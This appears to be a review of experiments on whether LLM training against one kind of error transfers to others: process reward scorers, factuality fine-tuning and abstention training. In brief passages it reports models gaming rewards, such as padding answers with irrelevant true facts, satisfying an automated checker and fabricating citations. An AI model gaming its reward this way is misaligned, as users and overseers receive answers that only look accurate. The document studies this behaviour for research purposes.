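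Medical training may carry over to mathematics better than the reverse. According to *MedPRMBench* (2026), mathematics-trained scorers miss most clinical errors, while a scorer trained on medical reasoning came fourth of ten on a mathematics test, with 55.3 to the leader's 73.1. The comparison is confounded because the medical scorer started from a newer general model, Qwen3-8B, which may already have been good at mathematics.

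Results are better for programming, which is closer to mathematics. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) found that mathematics-trained scorers were about as good as code-trained ones at choosing computer programs. Another scorer, *GPRM* (2026), also does well outside mathematics. In a test of recognising correct answers, it scored 0.65 on code and 0.58 on graduate-level science, close to the scores of a reward model many times its size. It is unclear from these scores alone how much is due to its step training and how much to what its underlying model could already do.

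Zeng and colleagues trained their own scorer on all 14 subjects, using about 84,000 solutions whose steps a larger model had labeled. They report that in law the new scorer gained 7.9% over a majority vote, against 1.3% for the mathematics-trained Qwen scorer (their table, as noted above, gives the Qwen scorer a smaller gain). To test whether the variety of subjects mattered, and not just the extra training, they trained one scorer on only the mathematics examples and another on an equal number from all subjects. The second did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it.

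This still does not isolate reasoning, because the labelling instructions treated a factual error as a bad step. The new scorer may have learned facts about law as well as how to check a legal argument. The labels also depended heavily on giving the labelling model detailed instructions and the right answer to each question. With both, people agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution was entirely correct. When Zeng and colleagues removed both, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%.

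### One scorer or six

If different kinds of error need different checks, a set of specialised scorers should work better than a single general one. Li and colleagues tested this with their six detectors from FG-PRM. They had trained the detectors on correct solutions into which a language model had inserted errors, and they used the detectors' combined scores to choose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem.

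| Method of choosing | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 88% | 48% |
| One scorer, trained to label steps right or wrong | 90% | 54% |
| One scorer, trained to name the error type | 90% | 54% |
| Six scorers, one per error type | 93% | 58% |

Six scorers did three or four points better than one scorer trained on the same examples. Separate causes of error could explain the gain, but so could the greater capacity of six networks. Another possible explanation is that the scorer that named error types predicted "no error" too often, because each type appeared in only a sixth of its training examples.

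The most useful experiment for transfer would test the calculation scorer on logical inconsistencies and the logical-inconsistency scorer on calculation errors. Li and colleagues report each scorer's accuracy only on its own error type, but they also tried removing one scorer at a time. Without the calculation scorer, the share of right answers fell by 4 points on grade-school problems and 5 on harder ones. Without the logical-inconsistency scorer, it fell by 3 and 4 points. If the scorers all detected the same errors, removing one should have barely lowered accuracy, so the errors they detect probably overlap only in part.

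Removing the scorer for false facts lowered accuracy by 3 points on both sets. This is odd, because grade-school word problems rarely depend on outside facts beyond ones like the number of days in a week. That scorer may have been catching other errors too. But the drop in accuracy does not show which kinds of error became more common, so the experiment cannot settle how much the scorers overlap.

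### Rewarding true statements along the way

Choosing a better solution does not make the solver more truthful. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, trained the solver itself and tested it on mathematics and factual questions. They started from the observation that reasoning models often do worse on factual tests than similar models without reasoning training, which they attribute to rewarding final answers.

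Such rewards could reinforce false statements. Suppose a model answers the question about Darwin's age by wrongly giving his birth year as 1808, calculates that he was fifty-one when *On the Origin of Species* came out, and concludes that he was already fifty. The conclusion is right, so an outcome reward makes the whole answer more likely, including the wrong birth year.

Li and Ng also give three theoretical arguments. The first is that training on hard questions is unstable because the updates are noisy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and only right answers earn a reward. Each training update is then some vector *g* with probability *p*, and zero otherwise. The average update is *pg* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)|*g*|². The standard deviation relative to the average is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is 1 when *p* is 50% but about 10 when *p* is 1%.

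They also argue that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare right ones, and that this variety produces more false statements. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question never earns a reward on that question, so it gets no signal to change that answer.

These arguments explain why training might leave an error in place better than they explain why it would create new ones. A model trained only on mathematics gets no reward or penalty for statements about birthdays, and the arguments do not predict how the training will affect those statements.

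Li and Ng's alternative, called FSPO, trains on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions. Each factual question requires several facts to answer and comes with relevant Wikipedia passages. A separate model compares each sentence of the trained model's reasoning with the passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

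The solver makes eight attempts at each question. Ordinary training makes everything in an attempt more likely if the attempt scores above the average of the eight, and less likely if it scores below. FSPO does the same, except that it makes a sentence less likely if the passages contradict it, even in a good attempt, and more likely if they support it, even in a bad one. If the passages gave Darwin's real birth date, the sentence with 1808 would become less likely even though the final answer was right. Training on the mathematics problems used the usual reward for final answers.

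The table shows scores before and after training. TruthfulQA and HalluQA (a Chinese-language test) measure the share of truthful answers, and HaluEval-QA tests whether the model can pick the correct one of two answers.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 65.2 → 89.5 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 77.5 → 86.2 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 35.7 → 75.5 | 51.6 → 74.7 | 33.1 → 68.3 |
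| TruthfulQA | 38.2 → 58.4 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 26.4 → 41.1 |
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 67.1 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 → 52.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

One training run can clearly improve mathematics and factual scores together, but this is not evidence of transfer because the training targeted both. A fairer test of the sentence rewards compares FSPO with a version of the first model trained on the same questions with rewards for final answers only. FSPO did better than this version on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training, although Li and Ng show the results only as curves. The sentence rewards therefore seem to have helped beyond the extra practice on factual questions.

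The size of the factual gains is harder to interpret. Guessing between two answers should score about 50% on HaluEval-QA, yet two of the starting models scored below 40%. They may have often failed to answer in the required format, in which case part of the improvement would have come from learning the format. Li and Ng also do not report how often the models declined to answer, which matters because mathematics training can make models less likely to do so.

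Li and Ng found weak evidence of negative transfer in the other direction, from factual training to mathematical reasoning. When they raised the number of factual questions from 4,000 to 8,000, accuracy on MATH-500 fell. They suggest that the extra factual training may have caused the drop, but the evidence is a single curve.

### Mathematics training and factual tests

If rewarding final answers causes factual errors, a model trained on mathematics with such rewards should do worse on factual tests. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a controlled test in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's long solutions, filtered to keep only those with right answers. Another was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. Neither was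 rewarded for individual steps.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising hallucinations (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

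Reinforcement learning improved every score here, including those on the healthcare exams, which depend heavily on medical knowledge. This counts against the view that answer rewards generally make models less factual. Imitation improved the mathematics and science scores but lowered most of the other scores.

The fall from 35.7 to 2.3 on HaluEval probably happened because the imitation copy gave answers that the test could not score. A model that guessed would do far better than 2.3%, so the fall should not be read as a loss of knowledge. The regular release of the same 14-billion-parameter model scored 70.7% on HaluEval when it answered directly and 5.5% when it reasoned first. An imitation-trained copy also produced more than 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of repetitive planning instead of a simple resignation email.

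The gain from 35.7 to 40.7 after reinforcement learning is doubtful for the same reason. HaluEval scores vary widely with how the test is set up. Li and Ng reported 48.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 38.4% for its Instruct version. Huan and colleagues, who averaged three HaluEval tasks instead of using one, reported 17.2% for Base and 64.6% for Instruct.

The comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning also has a weakness, because imitation used a learning rate 50 times higher, so each update could change the model much more. The damage may therefore have come partly from the size of the updates rather than from imitation itself. Uesato and colleagues, whose model imitated short solutions written by people, found that imitation left fewer faulty steps than rewarding final answers did.

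Reinforcement learning can also make some errors more common. Huan and colleagues made a similar comparison with 232,000 questions from many subjects, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the HaluEval score to 55.7%, while imitation lowered it to 10.8%. But the reinforcement-learning copy's score fell from 10.0% to 4.8% on questions about a passage, and from 67.7% to 51.2% on common-sense questions about time. The HaluEval score of another model they tested, DAPO-Qwen-32B, fell from 52.1% to 25.5% after reinforcement learning.

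## Experiments that train models to state true facts

Training that rewards correct reasoning usually doesn't check a model's factual statements. Truthfulness fine-tuning does, and trains the model to prefer the true ones. It clearly reduces the factual errors it targets. Its effect on other kinds of error is harder to judge because few experiments have tested for it, and those that have mostly report overall scores in mathematics and programming.

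### How truthfulness fine-tuning works

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, developed a version that needs no human labels. For biographies, it has four steps:

1. The model writes ten short biographies of one person.
2. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 splits each biography into single claims, such as a claim that the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris.
3. A smaller model checks each claim against the person's Wikipedia article. The biography's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.
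4. Training compares the biographies two at a time and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let *r*₁ be the current probability of the truer answer divided by its probability before training, and *r*₂ the same ratio for the other answer. Training reduces

ln(1 + (*r*₂/*r*₁)^β)

where β is a constant, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Both ratios start at 1, which gives 0.69. If β is 0.5, doubling the probability of the truer answer and halving that of the other brings the value down to 0.41.

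The only correct facts this procedure shows the model are ones the model wrote itself. If all ten biographies give the same wrong birthday, no pair favours the correct one. The score also does not measure how much a biography covers, so one with eight correct claims out of ten (0.80) ranks below one with five out of six (0.83).

A second version scores claims without using Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, the model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that agree with each other. This rewards the model for writing about things it answers consistently, whether or not those answers are true.

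### Early results on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues trained two of Meta's Llama models, each with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. The table shows the average number of claims per answer. The first figure in each cell is for a copy trained only to imitate the sampled answers, and the second is for a copy trained to prefer the truer ones, as judged against Wikipedia.

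| Model and task | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 10.8 → 10.9 | 6.3 → 4.5 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| Llama-2, medical questions | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 |

Wrong claims fell by 29% to 69%, and correct claims did not fall. Because the same kind of automated checker scored both training and test answers, Tian and colleagues also hired people to check some of the answers. By the human checkers' count, the accuracy of Llama-1's biographies rose from 58% to 85%. The version without Wikipedia cut wrong claims in Llama-1's biographies to 2.9, but correct claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6.

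*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on varied requests, using separate preferences for helpful answers and for true ones. The table gives the results on biographies. The win rate is the share of general requests for which a language-model judge preferred the model's answer over that of the model in the second row.

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Length relative to second row | Win rate |
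| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 82% | 27.1% |
| Then preference for helpful answers | 24.6 | 35.0 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Then preference for true answers | 19.8 | 23.9 | 78% | 40.8% |
| Then both preferences | 23.7 | 30.3 | 93% | 51.7% |

Training for helpfulness alone made the biographies longer and added more wrong claims than correct ones. Training for truth alone made them slightly shorter and made the model more helpful than imitation had, but less helpful than training for helpfulness did. The full FLAME method also changed the imitation stage by having the model learn from its own answers to factual requests instead of human-written answers. It produced 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong claims per biography, with a win rate of 51.2%. Compared with training for helpfulness alone, it reduced errors without making the model worse at following instructions.

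### Learning new facts can damage old ones

Lin and colleagues changed the imitation stage because of a result in a pilot study. They gave a small Llama-2 model access to retrieved documents, and it wrote more accurate biographies. They then trained the same model, without the documents, to prefer those biographies to the ones it had written without retrieval. Its wrong claims rose from 22.0 to 34.9 per biography, and its correct claims fell from 14.4 to 12.7. They suggest that the more accurate biographies contained facts the model had not learned, and that training on them made it more likely to produce unfamiliar claims.

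Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) tested the effect of unknown facts more directly, on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if its most likely answer was right every time. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of facts and tested them on facts outside the training set.

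The researchers trained one copy of the model only on unknown facts. When they stopped its training early, it correctly answered 95.6% of questions about highly known facts. Once it had learned all its training examples, it correctly answered only 55.8%. A copy trained for just as long on highly known facts scored 98.4%, so the length of training alone does not explain the drop.

This is evidence that errors can spread from one fact to another. Learning that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County, one of the unknown facts, gives no reason to doubt that Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind, one of the highly known facts. If a model stored facts separately, learning one would not affect the other. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a line across all the training runs and estimated that learning a set made up entirely of unknown facts lowered accuracy by 8.3 points on the trained kinds of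 question and by 3.0 points on seven kinds that the training did not cover.

One possible explanation is that a model trained to imitate answers it does not know learns to answer whether or not it knows. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that models tend to hallucinate on unfamiliar questions, and proposed training models to decline such questions or answer them in less detail. Another explanation is that new facts interfere with similar ones already in the model.

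Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. The researchers taught copies of a small Qwen model which country each place was in, then tested them on facts they had known before this training. After a million new facts, accuracy was 39 points below its peak when the places had realistic names, but no more than 4 points below when they had codes. If the models were learning a habit of answering regardless of whether they know the answer, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases, because they learned equally many new facts.

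With 10,000 facts per copy, the researchers also replaced parts of the realistic names with fragments of code. The drop was 10.3 points for the full names, 7.2 and 3.8 points for the two mixtures, and 2.1 points for pure codes. They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which learning a new fact changes the score of each possible answer about an old subject by

η × *a* × ρ

Here η is the size of the training step, *a* depends on how closely that answer resembles the new one, and ρ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two subjects. Because the model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to put Milan in Greece.

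Penalizing the model for moving away from the outputs of an earlier version of itself can prevent most of the damage. In a separate test with real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 points from its peak. With the penalty, the loss was about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did not test arithmetic or logic. If interference depends on similarity between subjects, it should mostly affect related facts and have little effect on a skill such as subtraction.

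### Rewarding true statements with reinforcement learning

The earlier methods select from answers the model wrote before training. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training, so the reward can penalize new errors as they appear. This matters because the model can find new ways to score well without becoming more useful.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering questions that need long factual answers. Their reward has three parts:

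*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*Q*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number that a web search supports. *Q* is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights on detail and overall quality, respectively. The "+ 1" avoids division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. An answer with a single, supported claim scores only 0.5, while an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82.

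The table shows averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share | Win rate against original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | – |
| Accuracy only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |

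The most accurate model was also the least useful, because it had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, for example, a model that was asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Including the judge's verdict in the reward largely prevented this.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version trained with rewards for accuracy and quality as their main model. It made roughly half as many unsupported claims as the original and followed factual requests at least as well. They report no tests of mathematics or code, so their experiment does not show whether the training affected reasoning errors. They also did not have people check the claims, so the model may have learned to satisfy the automated checker.

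A different team, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), did measure these other skills in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their reward is simpler. A larger model compares the whole answer with web pages and gives it 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns full marks. The team trained two Qwen3 models, which could already reason at length, on requests real users had sent to chatbots.

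| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims in biographies | 76.2% → 45.8% | 81.9% → 46.5% |
| Wrong claims about varied people, places and things | 47.6% → 29.2% | 50.5% → 28.9% |
| Wrong short answers (PopQA) | 71.2% → 26.8% | 82.2% → 46.6% |
| Wrong answers in graduate-level science (GPQA) | 50.0% → 28.3% | 55.1% → 37.3% |
| Grade-school mathematics score | 92.8 → 93.4 | 91.1 → 90.7 |
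| Advanced quantitative problems score | 80.7 → 82.3 | 82.8 → 83.8 |
| Mixed reasoning score (BBH) | 62.4 → 66.4 | 60.9 → 58.5 |
| Code score (HumanEval) | 83.5 → 86.1 | 85.5 → 84.6 |
| Code score (MBPP) | 67.4 → 67.6 | 65.7 → 65.0 |
| Score for following exact instructions (IFEval) | 87.2 → 85.2 | 86.1 → 84.7 |

Factual errors fell sharply, while scores in mathematics and code barely changed. The largest changes in reasoning scores were on BBH, where one model improved and the other got worse. The advanced quantitative test has only 272 problems, so the standard error on a score near 81% is about 2.4 points, which is more than either model gained. These results are fairly good evidence that the training had no large effect on these other skills, good or bad, but they don't rule out a small one.

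The scores on these other skills are weaker evidence that the method is harmless, because the researchers stopped training if any of them fell by more than 10%. Stopping early is a sensible way to build a model, but it prevents some of the damage that a test of negative transfer would look for. The scores also do not separate arithmetic slips from invalid inferences.

The choice of reward mattered more for general conversation. When Chen, Asai and colleagues instead rewarded Qwen3-8B for the share of its claims that were supported, its score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers to general requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With their own reward, it fell only to 53.9. Scores on grade-school mathematics stayed within a point of the original model's under both rewards. Training with a reward for overall quality, without fact-checking, raised the share of wrong claims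 in biographies from 76.2% to 80.4%.

Newer studies check facts in the model's reasoning as well as in its answer, as Li and Ng did with their sentence-level reward. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to keep each reasoning step faithful to supplied documents. They report that the models also did better on tests of mathematics, common sense and factual accuracy, which would be positive transfer from source faithfulness. They call this evidence suggestive and limited to small models. They also found that rewarding only final answers made unfaithful statements more common in reasoning that reached the right answer.

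According to *FARCA* (2026), a more precise reward can improve both factual accuracy and mathematics. The method tries to reward or penalise the part of the reasoning that states a fact, instead of the whole passage. Across four hallucination tests, it beat the strongest competing factuality method by an average of 1.75 points on one 3-billion-parameter model and 2.21 on another. It also had the best mathematics scores, but this comparison does not show that the factual reward caused the mathematical gain.

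Transfer is even harder to detect when the training set mixes several kinds of task. The training data for *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) included trivia, long factual answers and mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no answer. Because all of these were training targets, improvement on one would not by itself show transfer from another.

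### Whether the models simply say less

In data from Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B made fewer claims in its biographies after training, and the claims it left out were mostly false. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Of those 13.6 claims, 8.6 were correct, compared with 8.8 before training, and 5.0 were wrong. If the model had made fewer false claims only because it made fewer claims overall, correct and wrong claims would have fallen in the same proportion, leaving about 4.0 correct claims and 9.6 wrong ones.

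*FLAME* does worse on this test. After training only for truth, the model wrote biographies with 19.8 correct and 23.9 wrong claims. Randomly deleting claims from the starting model's biographies would have left about 19 correct and 24 wrong. On a set of other factual requests, though, the same training cut wrong claims from 29.0 to 19.0 and slightly raised correct claims, from 16.7 to 17.5.

Correct claims increased in some results, such as Llama-2's biographies in the first experiment and the longer answers from Meta's model, so saying less cannot explain those results. Padding could explain them, so the judge's verdict matters in Meta's case. Some later training methods also reward coverage directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares answers with a checklist of facts that the original model could already state correctly. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026)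 lists the information that a good answer to each question should include.

A reward can train a model to omit answers selectively while teaching it hardly any new facts. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, the trained Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When it was forced to guess, it answered 20.6% of questions correctly, almost the same as the 20.2% before training.

### New topics, new formats and other kinds of error

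A model that learns to write more accurate biographies of Darwin might also write more accurate biographies of Marie Curie, answer short questions more accurately, or make fewer mistakes in algebra. Only the improvement in algebra would be transfer between kinds of error. The main experiments tested some of these possibilities much more than others.

| Study | New topics | New answer formats | Other kinds of error |
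| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tian and colleagues | New people and medical conditions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lin and colleagues | Biographies and other factual requests | Not tested separately | Common misconceptions |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Six sets of factual requests | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | People, places and science | Short answers and multiple choice | Overall scores in mathematics, reasoning and code |

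All four studies found fewer factual errors on questions outside their training sets, which is strong evidence for transfer to new topics. One study also provides good evidence for transfer to new formats. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on ordinary chatbot requests, and wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions also fell. Some of those wrong answers were probably failures of reasoning, so the training may have reduced invalid inferences too. If so, it did this by making the model decline to answer more often, because accuracy hardly changed when the model had to guess.

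Lin and colleagues found that adding the preference for true answers improved scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. But they scored answers by how closely their wording matched reference answers, which is a crude measure of truth.

None of these four studies counted fabricated references separately, and the studies' rewards might affect such references differently. Meta's reward gives credit only for claims that a search supports, so an invented book should lower the score. The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* accepts any claim that the retrieved pages do not contradict. It penalises a real work credited to the wrong author, but an invented book could pass because no page mentions it.

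*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured fabricated references in twelve openly available models at different stages of ordinary training, using 900 questions about American court cases, science and medicine. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained to 56.7% after later training. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the later models than in the pretrained ones. A simple scorer based only on surface features of citations gave the later models' answers a higher score 86% of the time, mainly because those answers contained more citations.

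A reward that favours answers with many sources could explain these results, but the later models may also just be better at following an instruction to cite something. Naboulsi points out that distinguishing between these explanations would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do.

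## Experiments that train models to admit they do not know

Rewarding true statements can teach a model to decline questions as a side effect, as happened in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Abstention training aims to teach this directly. A model that learns to notice when an arithmetic problem is missing a number might also notice when it doesn't know someone's birthday, which would be positive transfer. But it might just learn to say "I don't know" more often about everything, and give fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

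### How abstention training works

A model has good reason to decline a question that has no answer, such as a word problem that leaves out a price, or one whose answer it doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (*R-Tuning*, 2023) trained models to recognise facts they didn't know. They asked a model a set of questions and checked its answers. They then fine-tuned it on the same questions, adding a statement that it was sure if it had answered correctly, or unsure if it hadn't. The trained models also recognised gaps in their knowledge on tasks outside the training set. The researchers concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over from one task to another. If so, training a model to abstain on one kind of question should reduce its errors on many others.

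Many later studies train on unanswerable questions, which are easy to make by deleting a fact from a solvable problem. In reinforcement learning, the researchers then have to decide what to pay for a right answer, a wrong answer and declining. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained models on competition mathematics. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used the same problems but also rewarded the model for explaining what was missing. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, used questions about who held a post or was married to whom at a particular time. Their rewards, leaving out separate bonuses for correct formatting, were:

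| Outcome | Shi and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | 0 | 0 | 0, plus credit for overlapping words |
| Declining an answerable question | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Declining an unanswerable question | 1 | 0.3, or 1 with a correct explanation | 1 |
| Answering an unanswerable question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

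None of these rewards deducts a point for a wrong answer. Let *u* be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and *p* the chance that the model gets it right if it is answerable. In the left-hand column, answering earns (1 − *u*)*p* on average and declining earns *u*. If *p* is 0.8, the model should decline once *u* is above 44%. But if the question certainly has an answer, *u* is zero and declining earns nothing, even if the model has no idea what the answer is. In the middle column, the model loses a point for declining such a question.

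These rewards therefore train models to spot questions that have no answer, but do not train them to admit when they don't know a fact that someone else knows. A model could become very good at declining unsolvable maths problems and still make up people's birthdays. A reward has to penalise wrong answers to train that kind of admission, as the scoring rule behind the guessing threshold in OpenAI's theory does.

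### Mathematics training and unanswerable questions

Shi and colleagues first measured how ordinary mathematics training affects refusals. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 solvable problems, rewarding right answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

In one of their examples, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1 and the erased number is 7. The altered problem omits the starting point. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That fits if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but 7 still fits too, so the altered problem has no single answer.

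Refusals fell for every model on all three sets of unanswerable questions, one of which was factual. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The models were already poor at declining, but this is still clear negative transfer, because training meant to reduce wrong answers in mathematics made them more likely to answer questions that have no answer.

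The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. Each cell below compares ordinary training with this version.

| Model | Declined: competition problems | Declined: word problems | Declined: factual questions | Right: solvable grade-school problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
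| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The three larger models learned to decline unanswerable problems with a modest loss of accuracy in mathematics. The smallest barely learned to do so until the share of unanswerable problems in training reached 30%. A share of 50% was too high for some models. At that level, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, compared with training that included no unanswerable problems. Faulty data may account for some of this loss. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable, so the training sometimes rewarded a model for declining a problem it could have solved.

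It is hard to tell whether the strong results on factual questions show transfer from mathematics, because every question in the factual test is unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues did not test any factual questions that have answers, so a model that declined everything outside mathematics would have got a perfect score. Both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models declined more of the factual questions than of the competition problems, which were closest to their training data. This may be because the factual questions were more obviously unanswerable, but the training set also contained no factual questions, so nothing in it discouraged the models from declining them.

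### Testing answerable questions as well

Liang and colleagues did test answerable questions from other subjects. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 worked examples from mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and other fields. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on competition problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table compares the original model with the final one. Abstain-Test draws mostly on the same sources as the worked examples, while Abstain-QA was new to the model.

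| | Abstain-Test | Abstain-QA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 9.4% → 68.1% | 30.0% → 40.1% |
| Answerable questions declined | 18.8% → 20.4% | 15.3% → 16.8% |
| Answerable questions right | 48.8% → 57.2% | 52.9% → 53.3% |
| Answerable questions wrong | 32.4% → 22.4% | 31.8% → 29.9% |

On Abstain-Test, the original model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. The final model was much better at telling them apart. It improved less on the unfamiliar test, where wrong answers to answerable questions fell by only about two points. The training therefore transferred somewhat to recognising unanswerable questions in new material, but there is little sign that the model became better at recognising its own mistakes. This is to be expected, because the reward never penalises those mistakes.

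The improvement in right answers on Abstain-Test probably came from the general training. When the researchers trained the model without the unanswerable questions, it got 67.5% of answerable questions right, declined 0.5% and got 32.0% wrong. Including them raised the share it declined by about 20 points and lowered right answers by 10.3 points and wrong ones by 9.6. Declining the same number at random would have lowered right answers by 13.5 points and wrong ones by 6.4, so the model was only a little better than chance at choosing which answerable questions to decline.

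Without the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions on Abstain-Test, but also 36.2% of answerable ones.

### Training on a single problem

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used just one problem to train models to decline to answer. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the initial rate is missing.

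Their method uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, is frozen and sees an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. The other, the student, sees only the problem. The student writes 32 attempts, and at each token training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token. It then adjusts the student to reduce

Σ *s* ln(*s*/*t*)

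where *s* is the student's probability for a token, *t* is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the student is 90% likely to continue by assuming a rate and 10% likely to say that the rate is missing, while the teacher's probabilities are 20% and 80%. The sum is then 1.15. If the student moves to 50% each, it falls to 0.22. The method doesn't need a right answer, or even a label saying that the problem is unanswerable.

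After ten such updates, Li and Gu tested the models on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science. The three figures in each cell are for the original model, the original model with the instruction in its prompt, and the trained model without the instruction.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right | Answerable questions declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% / 69.6% / 64.1% | 84.7% / 82.6% / 83.8% | 0.3% / 0.6% / 0.3% |
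| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% / 74.8% / 86.1% | 90.6% / 90.3% / 87.1% | 0.0% / 0.6% / 3.2% |
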